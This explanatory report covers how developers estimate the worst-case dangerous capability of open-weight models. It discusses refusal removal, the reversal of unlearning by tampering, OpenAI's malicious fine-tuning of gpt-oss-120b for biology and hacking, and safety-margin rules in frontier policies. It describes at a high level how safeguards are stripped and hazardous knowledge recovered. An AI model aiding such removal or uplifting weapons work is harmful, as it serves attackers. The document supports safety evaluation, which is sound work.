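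They measured knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test on subjects related to weapons of mass destruction. Its questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. They measured willingness separately, by counting how often a model complied with openly dangerous requests. Multiplying the two numbers gives what they call effective dangerous capability.

Knowledge rose with model size, from about 55% correct for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, but the modified ones complied with up to 95%. For a model with 85% accuracy, going from 5% to 95% compliance raises the product of accuracy and compliance from 0.04 to 0.81. A model with 55% accuracy and 95% compliance would reach only 0.52.

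With safeguards in place, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a developer testing them as released would see almost no difference between the smallest and the largest. Once the refusals were removed, scores rose with model size. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the only other family they tested.

The product is only a rough measure of danger. A model that knows nothing but always complies would still score about 25% on a four-choice test by guessing. A model may also recognise a correct answer in a list but fail to give useful instructions. The method of removal also matters. Fine-tuning lowered the models' accuracy on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while editing the weights did little damage. A developer that tests only a fine-tuned version could therefore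 underestimate how capable the model would be if someone modified it more carefully.

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge itself, using a kind of training called unlearning. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by Che, Casper and colleagues, tested whether the knowledge was gone. The researchers made or collected 65 versions of one Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, each trained to forget hazardous biology, and tried to bring the knowledge back with specially designed prompts or by tampering with the model.

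In one version, unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt raised it only to 28%, so a tester who relied on prompts would have judged the unlearning a success, but tampering raised it to 66%. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied unpublished prompting attacks, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 versions.

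The method that best resisted tampering limited the score to 36%, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation. A very short fine-tuning run recovered more than 30 points in every version that was still useful.

Tampering restored the capability that unlearning had hidden but added little more. No version scored more than a point above the original model's 70%, and tampering with the original raised it only to 71%. Che and colleagues used short training runs on a small model, so their results don't show how much a well-funded team could add. They do show that a developer that has used unlearning should base its allowance for later gains on the model's ability before unlearning, unless the removal survives serious tampering.

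### Applying these figures to a new model

A developer can't add one of these gains to a new model's test score, because how much a model gains depends first of all on the task. The largest set of evidence comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 5,000 existing test results and evaluated more than 2,000 further models. It estimates how well the best finished models perform, given the computation used to train the base model. It defines this ceiling as the score that only the top 2% of such models exceed.

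The ceiling was estimated from models released in one period, then checked against models from the next few months to see whether it had moved. If it hadn't, 2% of the newer models should have exceeded it. On four of the six tests, covering general knowledge, science and several kinds of reasoning, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising.

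Models that had received no further training were already close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. This fits the very large gains that outsiders achieved with Qwen2.5-32B, which were in mathematics.

The stable ceilings are only partly reassuring. A few months is short compared with the years a released model stays available, and slow growth could go unnoticed from one period to the next. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same standard tests, which may miss improvements that depend on tools or special scaffolding. They also acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise a previously stable ceiling.

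Extra thinking time also helps with some tasks more than others. It helped s1 a little in mathematics. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including some of DeepSeek's distilled ones, and found that more thinking time wasn't yet an effective way to improve their answers to questions that depend on knowledge. This makes sense, since thinking for longer can't help a model recall a fact it never learned.

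Gains also overlap, and sometimes one enhancement cancels another. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that under a limit of about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), the small reasoning model Qwen3.5-4B often kept thinking when it could already have answered. Forcing it to stop and answer raised its score by 56.2 percentage points on a test of difficult science questions and by 8.9 points in mathematics, so a tester who hadn't thought of this would have badly underestimated the model.

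The experimenters also trained the model to work within the limit. The trained version lost most of the benefit of thinking for longer, even when it was made to continue. Adding the gain from this training to the gain from longer thinking on the original model would give a total that no version of the model could reach. Davidson and colleagues suspected in 2023 that combined enhancements would bring diminishing returns, but had too little data to check. An allowance should therefore be based on tests of whole combinations wherever possible.

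The gains also depend on how much training a model has already had. METR's additions did little for GPT-4 after OpenAI had trained it, and DeepSeek's largest distilled model gained fewer points than the smaller ones. But Kimi K2.5 was already a strong agent when Cursor raised its score by 25 points. The results probably differ because METR made modest changes, while Cursor spent heavily on a narrow goal. Heavy training by the original developer seems to use up the gains available from small changes, but a larger investment can still improve the model.

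It is hardest to generalize from these tests to dangerous tasks. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming because computers can check the answers, which makes both training and measurement easy. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no public test that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and they warn that publishing one could be a security risk. The available substitutes mostly test knowledge, where further training and longer thinking have helped least.

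How much these gains would help an attacker depends on what holds the attacker back. If an attacker mainly lacks facts, the gains may be modest until someone supplies the model with the right documents or training data. If the attacker struggles to plan an experiment and work out why it failed, the gains could be more like those in mathematics. Hacking is closer to programming, where someone modifying a model can check results automatically and train on them at scale. A developer would have to measure these gains on its own model, as OpenAI did for biology and cybersecurity with gpt-oss.

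## Testing the worst case by fine-tuning the model before release

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, along with a smaller model, on 5 August 2025. Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated the risk of misuse by measuring how often the model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues consider this method flawed in a key way because it tests only the version the developer publishes. OpenAI therefore tested copies of gpt-oss-120b that it had trained to be as dangerous as possible, and used the results in deciding whether to publish the original.

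### The questions and the yardstick

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" capability threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the experiment was meant to determine whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because the model was far from High in that area and they thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

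No single test score marks the High threshold. OpenAI treated the scores of human experts as rough indications of it, and compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a hosted model it had already judged below High in both areas. If the fine-tuned model does no better than o3 on the relevant tests, it should be below High too. This holds only if the tests cover the abilities that matter, and it doesn't show how far below High the model is. In biology the margin was probably small, since METR describes o3 as close to the threshold and OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product from July 2025, as High.

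For the second question, OpenAI compared its model with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The last two came out while OpenAI was still running the study.

### Removing the refusals

Wallace and colleagues first used further reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of them, and its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, stayed steady. That matters because careless fine-tuning can damage a model, as it did in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests on Llama, and make it look safer than it is.

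Fine-tuning mattered most on Gryphon Free Response, a test that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The published model scores zero because it always refuses, while the fine-tuned biology model beat human experts, who score about 20%. The other three biology tests use harmless questions, which the published model seldom refuses. An evaluator who tested only the published model would therefore have recorded fair scores on those questions and a zero on the openly dangerous ones.

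### Training for biology

To make the model better at biology, Wallace and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning with access to a web browser, because browsing had improved the biology scores of earlier OpenAI models. They used public and internal biology datasets, and generated examples of flawed laboratory procedures because early experiments had shown that the model lagged furthest behind experts at finding such flaws.

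| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that few people outside the field have | 80% | Below | 1 point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Explain what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
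| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Too close to separate |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The expert scores were not all calculated the same way. On Tacit Knowledge, the 80% score comes from taking a group of experts' most common answer to each question. All the models scored below that but above 63%, the score of an individual expert who outperforms four-fifths of the others. On TroubleshootingBench, 36.4% is the score of an individual expert at that same rank, in a panel of only 12.

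The fine-tuned model was strong on written questions but weaker than good experts at working out why an experiment had failed, even after training aimed at that skill. Its one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge is too small to mean much. OpenAI's model card shows o3 ahead on that test too, though the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable because the study used a near-final version of gpt-oss.

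SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests of knowledge about pathogens, virology and laboratory methods. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In manual testing and longer design tasks, SecureBio found that the fine-tuned model was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers. SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were available, so OpenAI ran those comparisons itself and found both models competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

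The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven. OpenAI spent weeks on gpt-oss and gave it a browser and special training, but used the other models largely as it found them, with prompts designed to get around their refusals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what the other models could do after the same treatment. The error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is safer than the reverse when judging whether a release adds risk. But the study can't show how dangerous a fine-tuned Kimi K2 would be.

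The team also tried having many copies of the model answer each question and taking the most common answer. This didn't raise the score on Tacit Knowledge, the only test for which they report this result.

### Training for cybersecurity

The cybersecurity version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program or cracks a code to recover hidden text. Most of the challenges came from high-school and university competitions, and the rest had no assigned level. The model had a terminal with standard security tools and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions. Wallace and colleagues kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

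On those, training seemed to help slightly, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The fine-tuned model finished 3 percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI. The team also used five cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where an attacker has to combine several steps. No model solved any of them without hints. The study reports that some attempts succeeded with hints, but the model card reports no successes.

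Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to raise the scores. They trained the model on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and they had it propose several possible next steps at each point and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or raised the model's scores to o3's level.

An attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how far this would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula

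share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and α describes how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, each attempt is a fresh chance. If it is lower, the model tends to fail repeatedly for the same reasons. With an invented *p* of 5%, a 75% success rate takes 27 attempts when α is 1 and about 730 when α is 0.5. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the fitted curve reaches 75% after 367 attempts. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but a well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own machines could afford them. The cybersecurity result is therefore less reassuring for attacks that someone can rehearse offline.

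OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed this evidence and concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b didn't reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues judge that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open-weight models, without significantly advancing them. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### Why biology improved and hacking didn't

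Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and neither did much for hacking. According to Wallace and colleagues, the original model never refused a task in the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped because, even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time and found something useful only 4% of the time.

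Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misjudged time limits, misused its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out long tasks, so training on a few hundred hacking exercises could improve it only slightly.

In biology, the experiment mainly brought out ability that the model already had and connected it to information on the web. In cybersecurity, the model had little hidden ability to bring out and would have needed to become a better agent in general. The experiment is weaker evidence about what training for that could achieve. Cursor's retraining of Kimi K2.5 greatly improved an already strong agent, but it used far more training than 264 challenges could support. OpenAI used its own training methods, which are better than most attackers have, so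 the result is still some evidence about what modest attempts could achieve. It doesn't show the most that a company with a large budget and thousands of automatically scored exercises could add.

### What the data-filtering comparison showed

OpenAI tried to keep dangerous biology out of gpt-oss by removing some hazardous material from the training data and roughly halving the share of several biology datasets. To test whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing requests, then compared them. o4-mini is a hosted OpenAI model that performs about as well on general tests but was trained without the same reduction in biology data. They found that gpt-oss did no worse on biology than its general ability would predict, which suggests that the reduction had little effect.

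This is disappointing for anyone who hoped filtering would protect the model. Wallace and colleagues also see a possible benefit, because if removing the material made little difference, an attacker may gain little by putting it back. They didn't test this, and the comparison involves only two models that differ in other ways.

Filtering has worked better in other experiments. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reported that the models the *Deep Ignorance* team trained on filtered data were less able to produce harmful information and did just as well on most other tasks. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering may explain why the results differ, but they note that model cards often omit how much data a developer removed. A model can still learn from whatever data the filtering leaves in, so a developer can't assume a smaller enhancement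 allowance until it has tested the effect of filtering on its own model.

### What the experiment could have missed

Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have brought out the model's full ability. Their training sets were small and covered the skills unevenly, with many exercises in breaking codes but none involving previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds gave the model only a browser or a terminal, although other researchers have had better results from scaffolds that track progress and hand parts of a task to separate agents. They also did no further pretraining, the stage at which models learn most of their facts, even though many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

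All of these limits would make the measured capability too low. The tests themselves could make it too high or too low. Most tests are harmless stand-ins for steps that might hold an attacker back, and some have margins of error several points wide, about as large as the differences between the models.

It is also hard to tell how much effort went into the experiment. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, but its model card leaves cost estimates for later work. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. An attacker with the full assumed budget could therefore use about as much computation to change the model as OpenAI used to make it. Without a figure for the experiment, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close it came to that amount.

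### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on the method. METR based its comments on an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI first tried the method. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the comments, so the reviewers could influence those experiments.

OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the elicitation or the tests, and could take effect within 14 business days. METR didn't assess the model's overall capability or whether OpenAI should release it. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. At OpenAI's request, it removed one reference to the earlier draft, though it says its conclusions stayed the same.

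METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the test on published laboratory procedures. By then o3 had beaten the experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's ProtocolQA result could decide whether OpenAI classed it as High. An earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also added training data closer to the test, reported how much of a model's failure came from refusing, and published charts of how scores changed with more computation.

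METR understood that OpenAI had adopted nine of its 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight: five of the seven on elicitation, two of the six on extra tests, one of the three requests for information, and not the one suggestion about safeguards. In the model card, OpenAI reports acting on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. METR's figure of nine may come from that count of urgent recommendations.

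OpenAI turned down a proposal to use stronger scaffolding in all the tests, because it had already tried this in part and expected little gain from the rest. That expectation may well be right for gpt-oss, but the study lists simple scaffolding as one of its limitations.

METR counts one urgent recommendation as only partly addressed, and it is the most important one for outsiders. METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classing a model as High, and the reasons for them. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement from test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them.

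Even readers who accept every score in the study can't check the conclusion that the model was below High, or tell whether it was far below. METR suggests that developers could at least show their thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins. Developers could still update the thresholds as tests improve, but they couldn't quietly move them after seeing a result.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

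Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. It released the weights of the much smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July, after further testing that Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) had mentioned when Inkling launched. According to Thinking Machines, the helpful-only versions of both models gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

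Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and hacking, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and vulnerable users. They found no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Thinking Machines doesn't specify whether FAR.AI had the helpful-only versions. Without them, FAR.AI would have had to get past the published model's refusals first.

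Thinking Machines hasn't published scores for any of these dangerous-capability tests. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) covers weapons and hacking in one sentence about methods, followed by the overall conclusion, and its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) does the same for the smaller model. The software developer Simon Willison remarked that Inkling's card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

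Figures from another developer give the conclusion some support. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models on a virology test where human experts score 21.1%. Inkling scored 55.5%, just below the 56.4% of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was already available when Inkling was released. Inkling was therefore no great advance on this test, although both models scored far above the experts.

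Reflection AI, however, tested the models as published, and Thinking Machines reports only removing refusals. Neither test shows what the model could do after training in biology with a browser, the setup in which gpt-oss improved. This gap is awkward for Thinking Machines, whose main business is helping customers fine-tune models and which expects people to train Inkling for special purposes.

### How common these tests are

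Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for the ten most-downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing a model after tampering with it. The other nine families included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano and GLM-4.5. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may run such tests without reporting them. GLM-4.5 comes from Z.AI, which in 2026 co-wrote the framework that calls for developers to judge models by what fine-tuning could extract from them.

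Practice in 2026 has been mixed. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a programming model with 32 billion parameters. Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models, but it plans to include such training in later assessments. The assumption fits open weights poorly, because a non-expert can download a version that an expert has already fine-tuned.

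Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026 and rated the model's effect on risk as "Limited" in all four areas it assessed. The company's biology tests did not include a fine-tuned version of Beam, and in some of them Beam's refusals lowered its score.

| Release | Trained to stop refusing | Trained to be better at dangerous tasks | Dangerous-capability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
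| gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | Yes | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity | Published for the fine-tuned versions |
| Code World Model, 2026 | No | No | Published for the unmodified model |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small, 2026 | Yes | None reported | Not published |
| Beam, 2026 | Not in the biology tests | Not in the biology tests | Published for the unmodified model |

Published tests of this kind therefore remain uncommon, and among these developers only OpenAI reports training a model to be better at dangerous tasks. The strongest open-weight models have also changed since Casper and colleagues made their count. Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December and compared it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4, Muse Spark Open, Inkling 2 Small and Beam. None of these is in the 2025 sample.

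### Signs that a test has missed some ability

Even careful tests can miss some of a model's abilities. Meta noticed an example when it used gpt-oss-120b as a comparison model. On some hacking challenges, gpt-oss described a general strategy without carrying it out, which Meta calls a "soft refusal". It solved none of the eight hard challenges, while each of the three other models solved one. An evaluator who counts only open refusals would attribute this to lack of skill. Soft refusals probably didn't distort OpenAI's own study much, because the version trained to comply was little better at hacking than the original.

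On a ten-task test related to DNA-order screening, Beam's average score was 27.9%, but its best of three attempts on each task averaged 51.6%. Reflection AI attributes the gap to inconsistency. Reinforcement learning is good at making occasional successes routine, so someone who trained Beam on similar tasks might bring its average much closer to the higher figure. Part of the gap may be luck, because the test had only ten tasks and language models did the grading. Still, a developer that sees a gap this large has a reason to train the model before relying on its average score.

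Some failures come from the test setup. In Reflection AI's tests, some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, and their correct answers would have been scored as missing if the team hadn't removed it first. Meta found that its model did best on written biology questions with no opening instructions. The time-wasting and tool errors that held gpt-oss back in hacking are harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues take them as limits of the model, but they tried only simple scaffolding, and better scaffolding might have prevented some of these problems.

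### A checklist for judging a study

- Did the developer remove the refusals, and check that doing so hadn't damaged the model?
- Did it then train the model in the dangerous field, with the tools an attacker would have, and publish the cost?
- Were scores still rising when training stopped? If so, a longer run would probably have found more.
- Did someone read the failed attempts and separate inability from vague answers, formatting errors and trouble with tools?
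- How far is the average score from the best of several attempts?
- Did the comparison models get the same training and tools? If not, which model does the difference favour?
- Did the developer set its threshold before testing, and can outsiders see it?
- Could outside reviewers examine the fine-tuned model itself, and publish their findings without the developer's approval?

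## Turning the estimate into a safety margin

OpenAI tested a fine-tuned model and then had to judge whether its scores were low enough to publish the weights. It gave no figure for the safety margin, which is how far below the company's High threshold a model should be. A developer that wants to state its margin openly needs a rule that connects its test results, its enhancement allowance and its threshold.

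### The release rule

Let M be the capability that a developer measured and L the capability threshold. The developer should publish the weights only if

M + a + b + c(T) < L

Here a corrects for ability that the tests missed, b is what other people could add with present methods, and c(T) is what methods invented within T years of release could add. The developer chooses T and the skill and budget of the modifier assumed in b. It then estimates M, a and b. Its safety margin is L − (M + a + b), which must be larger than c(T).

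Adding these terms makes sense only if they share a unit, and test scores don't provide one. Companies that have put numbers on a margin have used effective computation, which they usually call effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines an increase by a factor of K as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what K times more training computation would bring. This is much like the compute-equivalent gain, but it also counts better training methods. In this unit, gains multiply, so the rule becomes

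M × a × b × gᵀ < L

where a and b are now factors, and g is the factor that new methods add each year. Multiplying assumes that the gains don't overlap, which is often too pessimistic.

Every term is uncertain. M comes from a limited number of questions and attempts, so it has an ordinary margin of error. Nobody can measure the term a directly, because a developer that knew what its tests had missed would fix the tests. The estimate of b depends on how much the developer spent on fine-tuning and how well it did the work, and g depends on a forecast. L is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how capable a model must be to give an attacker serious help.

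Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways to compare an uncertain estimate with a threshold. A developer can check that either its average estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval is below the threshold. They are discussing uplift, meaning how much a model improves what people can do, but a developer faces the same choice with capability. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they want the developer to run a larger test. That would narrow the error in M, but it can't show what people will invent later.

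The threshold also has to stay fixed. Raman and colleagues warn against judging each open-weight release only by comparison with the previous one, because the accepted level of risk would then rise with every release.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A developer estimates that its model would reach the threshold at 20 times its effective training computation. Fine-tuning in the developer's own laboratory improves the model by a factor of 4, which leaves a margin of 20/4, or 5. If later methods add a factor of 3 a year, the margin lasts for T years, where

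3ᵀ = 5, so T = log 5 / log 3 ≈ 1.5

or about 18 months. If the laboratory also missed a factor of 2, the margin is only 2.5 and lasts about 10 months.

| Assumption | Margin left | Yearly gain from later methods | How long the margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 18 months |
| The laboratory missed a factor of 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 10 months |
| Later methods add less | 5 | 2 | 28 months |
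| Later methods add less, and the laboratory missed a factor of 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 16 months |
| Later methods add more | 5 | 10 | 8 months |
| Later methods add more, and the laboratory missed a factor of 2 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 months |
| The threshold lies at 40 times, not 20 | 10 | 3 | 25 months |
| A richer modifier gains a factor of 12 from fine-tuning, not 4 | 1.7 | 3 | 6 months |

If the yearly gain is 3, misjudging the threshold, the fine-tuning or the missed ability by a factor of 2 changes how long the margin lasts by about seven and a half months. The yearly gain of 10 is Lifland and colleagues' central estimate, and it may be too high for one fixed set of weights. If later methods could never improve this model by more than a factor of 4, the margin of 5 would last indefinitely.

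A developer shouldn't use one yearly gain for every field, because hacking may improve faster than the recall of biological facts. If the yearly gain were a factor of 5 for hacking and 1.5 for biology, a fivefold margin would last one year in hacking and about four in biology.

The developer can also start from the period it wants to cover. To allow for two years of later methods and a missed factor of 2, it would need a threshold at 72 times the model's effective computation (4 × 2 × 3²). For three years, it would need 216 times.

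All these dates are central estimates, and the model could easily cross the threshold sooner. Suppose the position of the threshold, the gain from fine-tuning and the first year's gain from later methods each have about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2 of their estimates. Suppose also that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. After one year, the central estimate for the model is 12 times its original effective computation, below the estimated threshold of 20 times, but there is about a one-in-three chance that it has already crossed the threshold.

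### Buffers that developers have written down

In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a numerical safety margin (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections at each higher level. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of 6 in effective computation below the next level, and it promised to repeat them after every fourfold increase. A model that only just avoided the warning would therefore still be a factor of 1.5 below that level at the next test. This remaining margin allowed Anthropic to continue training while the evaluators worked.

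Anthropic also planned to test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Separately, its definition of level 3 included any model that could gain the dangerous abilities through further work costing less than 1% of its training cost. For gpt-oss-120b, whose training took about $4 million of computation, 1% would be about $40,000, but OpenAI assumed an adversary with at least $1 million.

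To use the buffer, Anthropic had to turn it into a pass mark. One group of tests measured whether a model could carry out tasks such as acquiring money and running copies of itself without human help. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, because it expected someone could easily make such a model more reliable. It set the warning threshold at half the tasks passed, which it described as a conservative choice that put the buffer into effect. The one-in-ten rule is a sensible allowance for enhancement, but it's hard to see how anyone could check that passing half the tasks corresponds to a factor of 6.

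Anthropic dropped both the factor of 6 and the 1% rule in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough for confident predictions about the precise buffer a model needs. In a website account of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the factor of 6, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need numerical predictions later.

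After that, Anthropic measured part of the interval between tests in months. Under the May 2025 version, it ran a full assessment once a model's effective computation had grown fourfold, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had built up. It used calendar time because it had no more precise way to measure those improvements. To pass, a model had to be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. It also included some headroom in case someone stole the model, or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, in the months after a test, though it called the effects of such events very difficult to estimate.

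Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 has no numerical buffer. For each threshold, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make for the safety of its models. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them if its competitors don't.

Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computation and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It wanted its early-warning tests to flag any model that might reach a critical level before the next round. It called for an adequate buffer but didn't say how large the buffer should be. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the warnings "alert thresholds". The company may test more often or adjust these thresholds if rapid progress makes the buffer too small. It may also adjust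 a threshold if a model triggers it but turns out to be far from the critical level. The framework's account of risk assessment doesn't specify the size of the buffer.

Google DeepMind's framework also allows the company to publish the weights of a model that has reached a critical level, but only if the company judges that the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable and that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. Such a release might be justified, but it would have no safety margin in the sense used here, because the model would already be at the threshold.

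Meta has published the weights of many models. Tse and colleagues cite its current framework, *Meta Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, as evidence that developers acknowledge how underdeveloped the methods for monitoring a model after release are. This makes any margin harder to improve, because a developer that can't see how much capability others have added to its model can't learn whether its last margin was wide enough.

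| Policy | Size of the margin | When the developer tests or reports again | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A factor of 6 in effective computation | After every fourfold increase, and every three months | Replaced in October 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "Adequate", with no number | After every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Replaced by later versions |
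| Anthropic, May 2025 | Some headroom for the following months, with no number | After a fourfold increase or six months of better elicitation | Replaced in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Adjustable, with no number in its account of risk assessment | When a new version is materially more capable | Version 3.1, the latest of the two listed here |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No number | Risk reports every three to six months | Version 3.4, the latest of the three listed here |

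The two companies designed these buffers mainly for models they host. In 2023, Anthropic planned that if it discovered its tests had understated the ability of a model already in use, it would stop offering the model to new customers, check existing uses for serious risks and add safeguards where necessary. Google DeepMind can move an alert threshold before the next test. A developer that has published the weights cannot take either measure. Anthropic expected that it might be difficult or impossible for a level 3 model to pass the required safety tests if its weights were public.

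A developer of open-weight models therefore shouldn't simply copy the factor of 6. If later methods add a factor of 3 a year, they use up a factor of only 1.3 in the three months between tests of a hosted model. For published weights, the buffer of 6 would last about 20 months. At a factor of 10 a year, it would last about nine months.

### Lower thresholds for open weights

Raman and colleagues propose a wider margin for models whose weights a developer intends to publish. They think some thresholds should apply as if a model had no safeguards, because present safeguards are so unreliable. They note that Anthropic had defined dangerous capability in biology and related fields by comparison with human experts. They would set the limit well below that level, for example halfway to it.

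They would also set the limit for intolerable risk at about the point where a model increases risk substantially, rather than waiting for a severe increase. By "substantial" they mean more than detectable. The margin should also allow for cheaper computing, wider access and growing expertise between revisions of the thresholds.

The halfway mark is hard to apply. On OpenAI's Tacit Knowledge test, the experts' score was 80%, so halfway would be 40%, and every model in OpenAI's comparison scored above 63%. On the virology test that Reflection AI used, Inkling scored more than twice as high as the experts. A developer that applied the mark to each test separately would have held back all these models. Raman and colleagues offer the halfway mark only as an example, and it makes more sense for the whole job an attacker has to complete, which no single test measures.

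Tse and colleagues cite this work when they argue that open-weight models need a different safety margin. Their framework has red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings. They consider four dimensions when deciding how close a model may come to a red line.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what rules and oversight | Anyone can run it in any setting without the developer's checks |
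| Threat source | The people, errors and model behaviour that could cause harm | Every kind of actor gets access, and fine-tuning by others makes behaviour less predictable |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a harm possible, above all those an attacker can't do without | The developer has to count what a well-resourced actor could extract |
| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand harm and recover from it | Defenders can also study, adapt and run the model |

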